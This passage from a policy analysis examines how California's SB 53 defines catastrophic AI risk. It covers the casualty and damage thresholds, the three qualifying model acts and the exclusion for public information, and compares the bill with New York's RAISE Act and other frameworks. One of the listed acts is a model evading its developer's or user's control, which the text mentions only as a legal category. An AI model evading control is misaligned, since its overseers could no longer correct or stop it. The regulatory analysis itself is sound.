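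A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of the bill restates this wording. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
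- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, a summary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the 50-victim threshold and these three acts as four separate kinds of risk. The statute requires both the harm and at least one of the acts. A model that escapes control but harms nobody does not meet the definition, and neither does a disaster that kills 1,000 people if the model did none of the three acts.

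This has some odd results. Suppose hackers use a model to poison a town's water supply through its computer systems, and 300 people die. Under SB 53, this would be a catastrophe if the model ran the attack on its own, but probably not if the hackers supervised every step, even if they could never have done it without the model. The 5,000 deaths from bad medical advice would not count either, since they happen one at a time.

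"Material" contribution is an easier test to meet than Meta's old "uniquely enable", because a model can contribute materially to an attack even if another model would have worked as well. The law also sets no explicit threshold for probability, so each developer has to decide whether a yearly chance of 0.1% is "material". Developers that focus mainly on severity will probably decide differently from those that focus mainly on likelihood.

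New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, had a stricter causal test that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum called this a narrower standard for liability. That version also covered only larger disasters, which killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. New York later revised the Act to bring it closer to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

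The differences between the states' definitions may not last. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Congress would have to choose one definition, and California's would be an obvious candidate. Congress's choice would matter most for an exception in California's law.

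### Dangerous information that is already public

SB 53 excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, which includes every frontier model). The statute therefore sets a kind of pre-AI baseline, since a developer may compare its model with a library or a website but not with a rival's chatbot.

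Suppose a textbook in public libraries explains how to make a poisonous gas. A model gives someone the same instructions, and he uses them to kill 60 people.

| Law or document | Do these instructions count as a risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general definition | Yes | Deaths are harm, and the definition makes no exception for public information |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Probably not | Much weaker models could repeat the textbook |
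| Code of Practice | It depends on the provider's tiers | The provider chooses what to compare the model with |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Only in the lowest tier | The model adds little to public information |
| California's SB 53 | No | The textbook contains the same information |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | No | 60 deaths are below its minimum of 100 people killed or seriously injured |

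If New York, Illinois or Congress used California's list of disasters without the exclusion, the instructions could count as expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The exclusion therefore needs as much attention as the figures for deaths and damage, which are easier to compare.

There is a good argument for excluding publicly available information. Without this exclusion, a developer might have to stop its model from explaining things that every chemistry student can look up, even though public libraries do not have to assess the catastrophic risk of their books. This would inconvenience many students while barely slowing a determined poisoner.

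But a model can make public information more dangerous by making it easier to find. In the earlier example, 20 people a year tried to grow a virus without AI, and the yearly chance of an attack was 0.2%. If a model only repeats public instructions but saves people so much searching that 40 now try, the chance doubles to 0.4%, which adds 20 expected deaths a year at 10,000 deaths per attack. An estimate of marginal risk would include those deaths, but under SB 53 the developer could argue that none of them count.

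The scope of the exclusion depends on what "substantially similar form" means. If the instructions are scattered over forty papers in three languages and the model combines them into one clear plan, a court might well decide that the form is different. It might well decide the same about a model that works out why somebody's experiment failed, since published sources don't contain that diagnosis. The exclusion also covers only information. A model that carries out a cyberattack by itself does more than provide information, even if the method is public.

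The baseline can also change over time, because the statute sets no date for it. If someone posts a model's dangerous answer on a public website, the next developer could argue that the information is now available from a source other than a foundation model. A court might treat the model that wrote the text, rather than the website, as the source, but after the text has been copied for a few years, it may be impossible to tell who or what wrote it first.
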